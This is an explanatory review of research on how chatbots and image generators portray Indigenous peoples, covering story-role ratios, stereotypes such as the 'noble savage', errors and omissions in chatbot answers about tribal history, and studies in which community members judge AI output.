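(8 ÷ 250,000) ÷ (19 ÷ 250,000) = 8 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.42

Characters described as Native American were more often dominant than subordinate. With only 27 characters, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The ratio for "Inuit" is 13 ÷ 0, which is undefined. When names have zero counts, the researchers add a small amount to each count, and adding 1 here gives 14 ÷ 1 = 14. Combining all three groups with known roles gives 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2, close to neutral.

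That average combines two opposite patterns. The stories show more about how Native American characters were portrayed than the ratio of 0.42, which might suggest that they fared well.

### Dreamcatchers and sick elders

One prompt was for a story about an American who teaches a friend a new hobby. In ChatGPT 4's story, Dale, "a Native American", teaches Jon, a curious New Yorker, to make dreamcatchers under an ancient oak tree. Dale attaches sacred feathers and tells stories about his ancestors, and Jon's view of the world expands. In a mild case of cultural flattening, the story does not name Dale's nation, although dreamcatchers come from particular peoples, mainly the Ojibwe of the Great Lakes.

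By the researchers' count, 18 of the 19 dominant Native American characters taught an antique hobby like this one. Six of the 50 prompts with unequal characters call for somebody who teaches a hobby or a life skill, so the teaching itself came from the prompt. But the models supplied the kind of hobby, and they gave dominant Native American characters almost no other role. If the 19 characters had been spread evenly over the 50 prompts, only two or three would have been teaching a hobby or skill. The others would have been star students, doctors, lawyers, chief executives or people paying for dinner.

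"Antique" is also the researchers' word. Many people make dreamcatchers today, and the paper does not list the other hobbies. The stories stereotype Native Americans by repeating the same kind of character, which leaves out nearly everything else that Native Americans do. There is nothing wrong with a single story about a man who makes dreamcatchers and enjoys teaching a friend. Replacing caps with feathered headgear, as an image generator did, was clearly exoticism, but it is unclear whether these stories are, because no prompt asked for a Native American in a role that ruled out old crafts.

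By contrast, 12 of the 13 Inuit stories feature a sick patient. In the printed example, also from ChatGPT 4, a doctor named James treats an elder in a remote Alaskan village by lantern light and with rudimentary equipment. James has to overcome "communication barriers" and "unfamiliar cultural practices". The elder has no name, never speaks and thanks him with a smile. The story also includes the line "borders did not define humanity", although Alaska is part of the United States and the elder is presumably American, like James.

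The prompt asked for a patient in need, which explains the illness but not the lanterns or the silence. No model made an Inuit character the doctor. In another story, ChatGPT 3.5 has Sarah, "an adventurous American", teach ice fishing to her Inuit friend Aana, although Aana would be far more likely to teach Sarah. In a story about Navajo people, a social worker called Alice drives through a snowstorm to bring food and medicine to a stranded family.

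Shieh and colleagues see two old stereotypes in these stories. The "noble savage" is a simple, morally pure person who lives close to nature and belongs to the past, and the "white savior" is a kind White person who rescues people who cannot help themselves. Two of the researchers tested these categories on 24 stories about various groups. They agreed on 75% at first and resolved most disagreements by allowing a story to contain more than one stereotype. The labels fit the printed stories well, but readers who do not accept them can still check simpler facts, such as who speaks and who has a name.

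### Native Americans as a school subject

In 68 of the 109 stories that mention Native Americans, they are only a historical topic that somebody studies in class. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines this more closely, but it uses the 150,000 classroom stories from the same collection, so it is not independent evidence.

They found 47 classroom stories that mention Native Americans, and over 75% of these treat them as historical objects of study. In a typical one, ChatGPT 4 describes Amy, who excels in social studies and whose essays show empathy "for displaced Native Americans and the heartache of Civil War soldiers". (The 68 stories in the larger study cannot all be among these 47. The others may come from workplace prompts about schoolteachers, unless the two papers counted differently.)

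Over three-quarters of the mentions of Native Americans are about the past, so at most 11 stories could have a Native American in the classroom. Amy's story would matter less if some of Amy's classmates were Native American. Still, an essay about the displacement of Native Americans is reasonable for a social studies student to write, and some of the prompts were about history class. Schools that left the subject out would rightly be criticised.

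Vassel and colleagues also object to how the remaining stories treat success. Ben, the economics student, is described as having "defied stereotypes". He wins a national competition and goes to Harvard, "inspiring many back home to break barriers". The researchers report that stories about Native American students in science, mathematics and related subjects overwhelmingly present success as extremely rare, but this claim rests on at most 11 stories. They also chose to print especially bad examples, whereas the first study tried to print typical ones.

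Their reading of Ben's story is fair, but another is possible. The model introduced a stereotype and then had Ben defy it, and it would be unlikely to describe a White student's talent for economics that way. But Ben is also a present-day Native American in a Chicago suburb who is better at economics than any other student in the country, and the dreamcatcher stories have no character like him.

### What the psychology supports

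Both papers argue that such stories can harm readers. The papers rely on two bodies of psychological research, neither of which involved AI-written text.

Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse at a task when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson described it in 1995 in a study of African American students. In a 1999 experiment that Vassel and colleagues cite, Asian American women did better on a mathematics test after a reminder that they were Asian, and worse after a reminder that they were women. Shieh and colleagues reason that names and pronouns in a chatbot's story could also act as reminders, even if readers do not notice them.

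That is possible, but results from laboratory tests may not apply to 100-word stories. The research that Shieh and colleagues cite also includes a famous 1996 study in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Other psychologists found no such effect when they repeated the study in 2012 with automatic timing.

There is less research on Native Americans, but it is more relevant. Stephanie Fryberg, a psychologist and member of the Tulalip Tribes, and several colleagues have studied how rarely Native Americans appear in everyday media and how often they are shown there as figures from the past. In experiments published in 2008, Native American students who saw sports mascots or Disney's Pocahontas reported lower self-esteem afterwards. The students did not necessarily dislike the pictures, so a flattering image can still do harm. This supports the concern about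 Dale, who is wise and kind and has the better role in the story.

In 2015, Covarrubias and Fryberg reported that successful Native American role models strengthened Native American pupils' sense of belonging at school. Vassel and colleagues cite this work to argue that erasure weakens belonging. The finding also suggests that Ben's story might help a Native American pupil, despite its clumsy wording.

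A mascot appears on a team's shirts and scoreboards, whereas only one story in about 4,600 mentioned Native Americans. A pupil who used these chatbots would very rarely have read about Dale, and would usually have read about Sarah and John. The evidence on invisibility is therefore more relevant than the evidence on stereotypes, but Vassel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little of it for Indigenous people.

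Neither group showed the stories to readers. In the later version of their paper, Shieh and colleagues say they did not examine how people respond to the texts. An experiment to test this would not be difficult to design. Native American pupils could read either ten ordinary chatbot stories or ten with the same plots and some Native American characters, then answer the questions about belonging that Covarrubias and Fryberg used.

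### Stories from newer models

Some of the same researchers later studied nationality in the 500,000 stories. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found 9,710 stories with a character from outside the United States. Characters with minority nationalities were over fifty times more likely to be subordinate than dominant.

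They then collected 292,500 new stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, with 1,500 for each of 195 countries, including independent Pacific states such as Samoa and Tonga. Each prompt named a country, as in "a star student from Iran". The bias towards the United States persisted even when the prompts no longer contained the word "American".

The main comparison is between 135 developing countries, which the researchers call the Global Majority, and the rest of the world, so there is no separate result for the Pacific. A search for foreign characters also misses most of the people in the earlier study, because Native Hawaiians, the Chamorro of Guam and the Navajo are mostly US citizens.

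Other recent work suggests that White characters are still a common default. Writers who tested a storytelling assistant for *Fabula* (2026) complained that characters they had deliberately left undescribed came out White. One got people who were "white and middle class", and another kept getting a White man in his forties. These remarks come from only a few writers, so they don't show how often this happens, and none mentions Indigenous characters.

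Medical educators use chatbots to write practice cases about invented patients. The review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* cites a study that found limited representation of Indigenous people in training scenarios about elderly patients. This suggests that chatbots may leave Indigenous elders out of cases used to train the doctors who will have to treat them, even though ChatGPT 4 put an Inuit elder in a sickbed when asked to show a kind doctor.

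### Companions with an assigned race

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or partners on services such as Replika and Character.AI. Users can often choose a companion's race. An Indigenous companion resembles Jarren in this way, but the model has to generate the character's personality as the conversation goes on.

*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) tested how three models respond when told to be a person of a given race, gender, income and age, for example a middle-income Indigenous woman of about 30. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Mistral's Ministral-14B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The prompts mentioned no personality traits. After each prompt, the model filled in two questionnaires that psychologists use with people, one about aggression and one about submissive behaviour.

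The researchers chose these two traits because they match old stereotypes, including that of the savage Indigenous man. They tested 300 combinations three times each. The table shows the average aggression scores, on a scale from 29 to 145, and how much more submissive Indigenous men were than White men, on a scale from 16 to 80:

| Model | Aggression, White | Aggression, Indigenous | Extra submissiveness, Indigenous men |
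|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 96.9 | 103.3 | 0.2 |
| Ministral-14B | 76.3 | 108.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 94.2 | 106.9 | 3.3 |

Indigenous characters had the highest aggression score of the five races in all three models. The gap between Indigenous and White characters was very large in Ministral-14B, mostly because its White characters scored unusually low. Across the three models, scores differed by only five points for Indigenous characters but by more than 20 for White ones. In Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, Indigenous men were also more submissive than White men, which is odd given the high aggression scores. Aggression and submissiveness also rose together for poorer characters in every model, so the models may be treating "Indigenous" partly as a sign of low status.

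Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-nano did not reliably distinguish Indigenous from White characters on aggression, and suggest that OpenAI may have deliberately reduced racial differences. But the 3.0-point gap behind this conclusion applies only to men. For women, their statistical model adds 6.8 points, making Indigenous women 9.7 points more aggressive than White women. This larger gap may be partly noise, since the evidence that race affected women and men differently in GPT-5-nano is weak when all the groups are tested together, but it is still too large to support the view that the stereotype had disappeared.

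A character who agrees in a questionnaire that violence is sometimes necessary might never mention it in conversation, and nobody has measured whether an Indigenous companion behaves more aggressively towards its user. All three models are small. The prompts, like those in the image studies, used "Indigenous" without naming a people, so the results cannot distinguish a Navajo companion from an Inuit one. Pacific Islanders were not among the five races.

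The researchers also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions and let them talk to a test version built on GPT-5-nano. Some wanted a companion who shared their background, and others wanted the perspective of another group. They disagreed about which details were meaningful and which were stereotypes. Some disliked open references to race but still expected culturally distinctive answers. The participants were Black, Asian, White or Hispanic, and none was Indigenous, so the interviews don't show what an Indigenous user would want from an Indigenous companion, or whether they would want one.

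## Chatbot answers about Indigenous history and culture

When someone asks a chatbot for facts about a people, it matters whether the answer is true, whose account of events it follows, and whether outsiders should have the information at all. These concerns differ from those about chatbot stories because the user has already named the people, while in a story the chatbot has to invent the characters.

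Ghosh and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 as evidence that chatbots handle Indigenous history and culture badly. By their account, ChatGPT overlooked Indigenous perspectives when it summarised American history, OpenAI's GPT-4o missed subtleties in Native American views of animals, and AI tools got the names of tribes wrong. The original studies support less than this, because none was designed to measure how often chatbots make mistakes, and in one of them nobody asked GPT-4o about Native American views of animals.

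### Ten people read about their own tribes

*Tribal Knowledge Cocreation in Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (not the team that tested AI companions), is the most useful of the three. They interviewed ten members of nine American tribes over Zoom between 20 and 22 December 2023. Each person read a chatbot's responses about their own tribe's history and culture, then described what was missing or biased. The paper does not name the chatbot, include the prompts or give a count of errors.

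Each reader judged the chatbot answers against what they knew about their own people. Outsiders could not have supplied that knowledge, but with only one or two readers per tribe, it is unclear whether other members would have agreed with their judgments.

Several objections concerned names. The chatbot used the federal government's official names, such as "Yankton Sioux Tribe", but the interviewees wanted the names the tribes use for themselves. The chatbot also gave "Brule Sioux" as an alternative name for the Sicangu Lakota. White people introduced that name, and a Sicangu Lakota member considers it disrespectful.

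Ghosh and colleagues call the chatbot's use of "Brulé" a misidentification, but it is another name for the Sicangu. "Brulé" is French for "burnt", a loose translation of "Sicangu", and a related tribe is still officially the Lower Brule Sioux Tribe. An encyclopedia would list the name as correct. The paper also reports that Yankton people call themselves "Honkawan", which is probably a mishearing of Ihanktonwan, and a chatbot that learned from the paper would repeat that error.

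The interviewees found that the chatbot's answers about history mostly followed the view of the government and other outsiders. The response about the Cheyenne and Arapaho left out the Washita Massacre of 1868, a major event in their history. According to Wang and colleagues, the chatbot also misdescribed the outcome of the Relocation Act of 1956, which encouraged Native people to move to cities for work. They say people moved separately to various urban areas instead of to big cities such as Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles. This is the paper's clearest example of a factual error, but it is doubtful because many thousands of Native people did move to those big cities. An answer that named only those cities would be incomplete but not false.

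A Muscogee member noted that the chatbot mentioned the stomp dance without explaining its origin. The dance keeps the everlasting fire, which is at the centre of Muscogee religion. A Kickapoo member, however, said that some ceremonies are only for members of the tribe. More detail might therefore have made the chatbot's answer about the Kickapoo worse.

### Textbook summaries and test questions

*AI Meets AI* (Washburn and McCutchen, 2024) describes a teaching exercise in which students at a small Midwestern college and a regional university in Texas critiqued book reviews and textbook chapter summaries that ChatGPT wrote. The students judged the texts by the standards of ethnohistory, which combines written records with evidence such as oral tradition to recover the history of peoples whom the written record neglects. They learned to spot Eurocentric narratives in ChatGPT's output, which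 treat the Europeans' side as the whole story.

The article offers other instructors a template, and its abstract gives no number of students, summaries or errors. The task also makes it hard to tell whether bias in a summary comes from ChatGPT or the textbook, because an accurate summary of a chapter written from the settlers' side will have the same bias. To attribute the bias to ChatGPT, a student would have to show that the chapter included Native perspectives and the summary left them out.

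In *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment*, Nyaaba, Zhai and Faison (2024) compared ordinary GPT-4o with a customised version they had built, using both to write science test questions on predators and prey for pupils in Ghana, the United States and China. The customised version had a framework of cultural factors to cover and asked the teacher about the class first. Ordinary GPT-4o told pupils to think of a predator and its prey from their own region. The customised version wrote separate questions for each country, and those for the United States included Native American views on wolves.

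GPT-4o left Indigenous views out of a test question that had not asked for them, rather than misstating them. The customised version, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, included them because its instructions called for Indigenous knowledge. The researchers judged the results against their own framework in a single demonstration, and they recommend that experts review such questions in future. Nobody checked whether what the tool wrote about wolves was true of any particular nation.

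Nyaaba and colleagues acknowledge that the customised version treated each country as culturally uniform. The phrase "Native American views" groups together more than 570 federally recognised tribes in the United States. Although Indigenous language was one of the framework's main factors, and the tool translated key words into Akan for Ghana, the American questions were in English.

### Three ways for an answer to fail

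A chatbot can state something false, such as the wrong date for a battle. It can give a true account that tells only the settlers' side. Or it can confidently explain something a community does not share with outsiders. Fact-checking targets false statements and mostly misses the other two problems.

Automatic fact-checkers usually split an answer into single claims and look each one up in a trusted source:

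factual precision = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose a chatbot wrote that in November 1868 George Custer led the Seventh Cavalry against a Cheyenne village on the Washita River, and that the chief, Black Kettle, died there. All six details (the date, commander, regiment, target, place and death) are correct, so the answer would score 100% for accuracy. But it leaves out that many of the dead were women and children, and that Black Kettle had asked an army officer for peace about a week earlier. Wang and colleagues' interviewee read an answer that omitted the attack entirely, so a fact-checker would have no claim about it to check.

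A second score could measure omissions. Someone would list the points a good answer should include, and the checker would count how many appear. That would catch the missing massacre only if the list included it. A list written by Cheyenne historians would probably differ from one based on army records.

Tests of factual knowledge also depend on who writes them. SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of short questions, each with a single agreed answer. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, concludes that SimpleQA treats knowledge from English-language archives as the standard of fact. The audit also found a cluster of questions about Colombian municipalities, which it attributes to the interests of individual question writers. Knowledge that a people passes on orally can hardly enter such a test, because each answer needs a document to confirm it. A very high SimpleQA score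 therefore doesn't show that a chatbot can accurately report what Cheyenne families tell about the Washita.

A chatbot's answer about restricted knowledge can be harmful because it is accurate. If a chatbot correctly described a ceremony that the Kickapoo keep to themselves, a fact-checker would approve the answer despite the harm. If the chatbot invented the ceremony, a checker outside the tribe could not tell. Kickapoo people could, but they might have to reveal the real ceremony to prove the mistake. Wang and colleagues do not report that their chatbot described a closed ceremony, so the Kickapoo member's remark is a warning about what could happen.

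Chatbots would do better to adapt their answers about ceremonies to the nation, and for some questions to say that the knowledge is private and refer the user to the tribe. Refusing every question about ceremonies would be too crude, because it would also block the explanation of the stomp dance that the Muscogee member wanted.

### Newer tests

Published error rates for current chatbots on Aboriginal, Māori, Hawaiian, Sámi, Inuit or First Nations history and custom are hard to find and may not exist. This remains the main gap in the research, despite tests from 2025 and 2026.

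Some recent work concerns Australian schools, where the national curriculum requires teachers to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (The Point, 2025) describes tests of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot using requests a teacher might make. The prompts ranged from simple to complex, to imitate teachers with different levels of competence in the subject. The researchers report "alarming failures". La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* announces what may be the same study. The study's leader, Scott Alterator, warns that AI could perpetuate cultural ignorance and tokenism.

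Neither phrase gives an error rate. The concern is still reasonable, because The Point also reports that more than half of teachers over 35 lack confidence with this material. Teachers who lack confidence have more reason to ask a chatbot and are less likely to notice a bad answer.

One of the article's examples, the acknowledgement of Country, fits none of the three failures. It is a short statement, often made at the start of a class or meeting, that recognises the traditional custodians of the place. A chatbot can easily produce one that names the right people and reveals nothing private. The researchers object that an acknowledgement should be personal and meaningful to the person giving it, which a template is not.

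Results from India suggest that chatbots may be more accurate when they answer direct questions about a culture than when they write stories about it. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India marked cultural errors in stories by six models, and errors were common in all six. The models then answered separate questions based on the marked passages with surprisingly high accuracy. A model may therefore have the right information about a custom and still get it wrong in a story. If this also holds for Indigenous peoples elsewhere, accurate answers to direct questions would not show that a chatbot's lesson plans or stories are reliable.

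### Asking in Fijian, Tongan or Northern Sámi

Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on Pacific languages in *CaLMQA*, which tested seven models of that year in 23 languages. They hired native speakers to write questions that people from their own culture would be likely to ask and that needed at least a paragraph to answer. The speakers wrote 75 questions in Fijian, 25 in Samoan and 10 in Tongan.

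The researchers first ran an automatic check for basic problems, such as answers in the wrong language or with repeated passages. Averaged across languages, 92% to 95% of answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o passed. Only 21% of answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B passed, mostly because it answered in English or Spanish. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned an error message for questions in Tongan, and all seven models had some trouble with that language.

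Passing this check says nothing about truth. A fluent paragraph in Tongan about an invented custom would pass.

Native speakers rated the content of answers from three of the models in five languages. Fijian was the only Pacific language among them, and nobody rated the Samoan or Tongan answers. One person rated all the Fijian answers, 30 to cultural questions and 30 to general ones, mostly on science. Arora and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about any single language from so few raters, so there is no Fijian error rate to report.

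In the results for all five languages together, which include English, German and Hindi, an answer to a general question had a 67% chance of getting a higher rating than an answer to a cultural one. Claude 3 Opus got the top rating for 56% of its answers to general questions (28 answers) and 32% of its answers to cultural ones (16 answers). All 12 mistakes about dates, names and events were in answers to cultural questions, though the researchers point out that those questions probably called for more dates and names.

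Omissions predicted the ratings better than factual errors did, accounting for 74% of the variation compared with 56% in separate statistical models. Most of these ratings do not concern Indigenous peoples, but they support the interviewees' complaint that an answer can be poor because of what it leaves out. Arora and colleagues also note that automatic fact-checkers work mainly in English and do not assess what an answer includes or leaves out.

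The available evidence on the Sámi concerns language, not history or custom. *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (2024) lists Northern Sámi among the languages with almost no training data, which it defines as a share below 0.00001%. Native speakers preferred translations from Neurotõlge, a dedicated translation service from Estonia, to those from OpenAI's GPT because they seemed more precise. The paper also notes that researchers who do not speak the language have difficulty monitoring what a model writes in it.

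Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, and current ones probably write better Samoan and Northern Sámi. But better grammar would not change where the content comes from. A model trained mainly on English-language books about Samoan history could repeat their account in excellent Samoan, and a reader might trust it more because of the language.

### What web search changes

Searching the web before answering should reduce a chatbot's false statements when a good page exists, as it does for many tribes. Most of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed recommended tribal governments' websites as a source, and a Sicangu Lakota member said the tribe's website and social media pages had plenty of information. A chatbot that read those pages could find the name the tribe prefers. Search also lets users see who wrote the page behind an answer, which they cannot do when the answer comes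 from training alone.

But a search can also return pages that disagree. *Whose canoe?*, an opinion piece in Islands Business, describes an online argument about the canoe in Disney's *Moana 2*. Some Papua New Guineans thought it looked like their *lagatoi*, a traditional sailing canoe. Others, including scholars from Papua New Guinea, replied that the design belonged to Solomon Islands, and Millicent Barty, an artist from there, had helped guide the film's depiction. According to the article, at the height of the argument ChatGPT began to answer that the canoes came from both countries.

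The article attributes the change to the chatbot learning from the debate. Web search is a more likely explanation, because companies do not normally retrain a model within weeks, and OpenAI had begun adding search to ChatGPT shortly before the film came out. Chance could also explain it, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. The article prints no transcripts, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. "Both" was a poor answer because it presented a disputed design as jointly owned, when ChatGPT could have reported who claimed it and why.

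Web search does less to correct accounts that tell only the settlers' side. If most pages about an event draw on government records, a summary of the top results will too, and its links will make it look well supported. Much of the knowledge that would balance the account is not on the web. Wang and colleagues' interviewees said their tribes pass on knowledge mainly by word of mouth, with elders telling stories to younger people.

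Web search could lead chatbots to reveal more restricted knowledge. Early anthropologists published much that communities now consider private. For example, an 1899 book by Baldwin Spencer and Francis Gillen describes central Australian ceremonies that only initiated men may see, and its copyright has expired. A chatbot that found the text online could summarise it accurately and cite it correctly for anyone who asked.

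None of these studies compared the same chatbot with search switched on and off, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The comparison would be simple to run. Members of an Indigenous people could write the questions and judge both sets of answers without knowing which set was produced with search.

Another option is to control what the chatbot retrieves. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes software that finds Indigenous knowledge in published research about the Canadian Arctic, using categories that the researchers developed with Inuit partners. Communities can then see how the literature represents them and decide what should be accessible. The project deliberately leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. In the longer term, it aims to have AI systems defer to community-approved sources and credit them properly. The software partly uses language models to find the material, and an early inspection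 showed that they had made up some connections and credited others to the wrong source, so people still have to check the results.

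## Studies in which the people depicted judge the output

*Povos indígenas e a (co)criação artificial* (Potiguara, 2024) recounts how journalists from the Brazilian channel TV Globo filmed a Bororo funeral rite and broadcast it on a Sunday night, including parts that Bororo custom keeps from women. An outsider checking the footage for errors would have found none. A Bororo man who later made his own video of the rite cut the parts kept from women.

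Outside researchers can tell whether an image shows feathers or a cap, but they are likely to miss plausible errors, such as a real garment worn on the wrong occasion, and they may not know which details to examine. People from the culture can catch more of these errors, but they also disagree, and it is rarely clear whom a handful of them represent.

### Seventeen artists and Midjourney

AIAI (Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity) began in 2023 under Thea Pitman, a professor of Latin American studies at the University of Leeds. According to *Thea Pitman*, an N8 CIR interview about the project's pilot, 17 Indigenous artists, writers, thinkers and community leaders from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru took part. They met the researchers in online focus groups, wrote prompts with them and discussed the pictures. The pilot used only Midjourney, versions 5 and 5.1, because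 one researcher was already trying it out.

Pitman's *'These Aren't My Relatives!'* presents Midjourney pictures with the prompts used to make them. Some prompts were only the name of a people ("Kaingang", "Tikuna" or "Tupi Guarani"). Others listed elements of a scene, such as "Brazil, Indigenous, ritual, dance, smoke". One included a "mud hut", so any hut in that picture would have been requested, whereas Meta AI drew one by default for an Aboriginal Australian's house. Indigenous people in Brazil often call one another *parentes* (relatives), so the title denies that the people Midjourney drew are fellow Indigenous people.

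To get the artists started, the team suggested asking Midjourney how Indigenous peoples would be living in 50 years. Potiguara, who joined the project and belongs to the Potiguara people, reports that the pictures looked futuristic but were full of stereotypes. The people in them resembled colonial chroniclers' descriptions, or peoples who have had little contact with outsiders. Nobody in the pictures was using a mobile phone. The participants wondered whether this was because phones would look different by then or because the pictures reflected a belief that Indigenous people don't have them. Running the same prompt without the word "Indigenous" would have helped to settle this, but Potiguara doesn't mention anyone doing so.

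The artist Mariela Tulián noticed that Indigenous children always looked serious, while the non-Indigenous children, mostly white, were smiling. The artists contributed the idea of looking for features such as smiles and phones, when outside researchers had mostly examined clothes, skin and buildings. Once somebody has named such a feature, a researcher with no knowledge of the culture can check for it in hundreds of pictures.

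Other objections were about how the picture was made, so changing its content would not resolve them. Potiguara describes how an artisan who makes a necklace for a particular person goes into the forest, chooses the seeds and gives the necklace life through the ritual of making it. Participants asked whether something they made with Midjourney could have a soul.

*Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025) reports an "unexpected positive reaction" from participants, who were largely critical of the pictures but enthusiastic about how much control they had over representing themselves. Six Indigenous artists and writers later contributed their own chapters to the project's book, *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* (University of London Press, 2026), and Potiguara co-wrote another. Tulián's chapter is called "I Even Dream about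 AI", and Haylly Zamora Aray's is "From an Account of One's Own to a Model of One's Own". The project's next step is a custom generator that runs offline on Stable Diffusion and that participants can train on their own material, such as textile patterns.

The enthusiasm may not be typical. The team's conference abstract, *AIAI*, explains that the project was for people who were already curious about the tools, so anyone who rejected them outright had little reason to join. The team already knew the tools would be biased and wanted to see how artists responded, not to measure the bias. Its accounts give no count of good and bad pictures and no individual ratings. AIAI is therefore good evidence of which faults these artists noticed, but only weak evidence of how common they were.

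### Students looking for failures

*Going PLACES* collected far more judgements. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities recruited students in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and the Indian cities of Mangalore (Karnataka) and Phagwara (Punjab). The students did red teaming, deliberately searching for prompts that make a system fail. Each prompt returned 12 pictures from several models, with the models' names hidden. Students submitted harmful pictures with notes on what was wrong, and university staff checked each submission. In 12 weeks at each university, at least 524 students submitted 26,139 pictures.

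Some failures are obvious to anyone. For "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", a model drew a white man operating on a sheep instead of a surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana and Togo. Without local knowledge, a viewer would probably miss others. A student in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, when Ga custom forbids fishing, and another objected to one of a man waving with his left hand. In Karnataka, a prompt for a performer of Yakshagana, a local form of dance theatre, produced the costume and make-up of generic "classical dance".

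The Tuesday picture also shows that an output can be harmful even when the model makes no error. The prompt named the day, so the model did what the student asked. Many other submissions are similar, including prompts for Muslims gambling in Mecca. They show what offends people without showing that the model misunderstood the culture.

According to the paper, the "most recurring failure mode" was the inability to draw culturally significant objects correctly. This finding comes from comments that students wrote when the harm or the method of attack did not fit the listed options, and only 15.3% of the pictures have such a comment. Nigeria had so few that the researchers left it out. A language model sorted the comments into 60 groups per region, each with up to ten prompts, and two researchers interpreted the groups. Among the harms listed on the form, students ticked "stereotype and bias"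 most often.

The instructions may also have affected the ranking. Organisers encouraged students to use local metaphors and cultural symbols that a model might misinterpret, which may partly explain why misinterpreted symbols came up often. Students submitted only failures, so the collection doesn't show how many prompts worked and can't provide an error rate for any model.

*Going PLACES* compares its results with those of an earlier online challenge that was open to anyone, in which an estimated 57% of participants were North American. In that challenge, 74% of prompts contained a culturally specific term, compared with 58% in *Going PLACES*. The local students' references covered a wider range of subjects, with more about food, rituals and places and fewer about art. One person wrote a large share of the online challenge's prompts, so the 74% may not be typical of outsiders.

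This study is not specifically about Indigenous peoples. The researchers chose participants by university and did not ask whether they belonged to an Indigenous people. Some students may also have been judging a culture other than their own. The prompts from Punjab included one about "people of Jharkhand doing their sacrifical rites" and another about a Tamil man cutting his nails on a Thursday. Both concern people from other parts of India, so the students were outsiders to those cultures unless they had roots there.

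### Eight panels and one generator

*Back to the Communities* began as a plan to build a checklist for scoring cultural sensitivity. In three online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom called themselves experts, the cultural specialists warned against any universal test. Participants often felt that a picture was wrong but couldn't explain why. One from Switzerland could only call the pictures "kind of off." The team gave up the checklist and had people rate and discuss pictures of their own countries instead.

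Eight small panels, from Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda, rated 312 pictures from Google's Gemini. Each panel had a member of the research team and a few compatriots. Gemini made three pictures for each of 13 prompts per country, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in Ireland". The panels found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and something demeaning in about half of those.

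Raters on the Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Kazakh and Ugandan panels repeatedly complained that garments from their own cultures appeared in overdone versions that people do not wear. Outsiders easily miss this kind of exoticism because the garment is real and they don't know what the everyday version looks like.

The panels differed widely in how often they found pictures demeaning. Ugandans called 60% of their pictures demeaning, many of which showed rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. Nigerians called 3% of theirs demeaning. The Swiss found every picture stereotyped but none demeaning, because the stereotypes matched the image Switzerland promotes to tourists. A stereotype may hurt less when the people depicted helped to create it and can replace it.

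These groups are nationalities, and the researchers acknowledge that equating cultures with countries is a weakness. No panel represented an Indigenous people. In the workshops, a man from Myanmar said he had tried almost every AI platform for pictures of the culture of the Rohingya, a persecuted, mostly Muslim minority. The faces and objects he got were not Rohingya, which a panel representing all of Myanmar might not have noticed.

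### What agreement measures

The study used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the members of each panel agreed:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means the ratings match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance. Averaged over seven questions, the score was 0.53 for the Pakistani panel, 0.42 for the Irish panel, 0.01 for the South Korean panel and −0.06 for the Nigerian panel.

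Alpha can be low even when raters agree on most pictures. Suppose one of three raters calls 3 of a country's 39 pictures demeaning and the other two call none demeaning. All three agree on 36 pictures, or 92%, but alpha is about zero, because when almost every answer is "no", chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. This may explain why Nigeria's alpha for demeaning content was 0.00.

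High values can also be misleading. The Swiss average of 0.29 includes two scores of 1.00, for stereotypes and for demeaning content, where all the raters gave the same answer to every picture. With no variation, the formula divides zero by zero, so the 1.00 is only a convention. The other five Swiss scores average 0.01.

Agreement also depends on who is on the panel. The Irish and Pakistani panels, which agreed most, consisted of women in the same age range. On the Nigerian panel, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture demeaning, and two men did not. On the South Korean panel, the youngest member objected to faces with double eyelids, which she connected with pressure to look a certain way, and two 57-year-olds did not. A researcher could raise alpha by recruiting people who resemble one another, without making their judgements more accurate.

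Averaging ratings can hide the right answer to a question of fact. The picture of Bavarian lederhosen, which only the Swiss German rater recognised as foreign, got 5, 4 and 1 out of 5 for coherence, and the average of 3.3 makes it look passable. No single rater has the right answer on whether a picture is demeaning, so the spread of opinion is part of the result. Studies should therefore publish individual ratings with some information about each rater, and record factual corrections separately from feelings.

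### Scores, coders and members of the culture

Few studies so far have asked the people depicted to judge the output. *Back to the Communities* reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and classed only two as community-based. The main alternatives are CLIP similarity, which cannot distinguish accurate pictures from inaccurate ones, and having researchers code the output, as in the study of human-zoo captions.

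| | CLIP similarity | Coding by researchers | Judgement by members |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Sets of pictures that look alike | How often a listed feature appears | Wrong details, and accurate ones that should not be shown |
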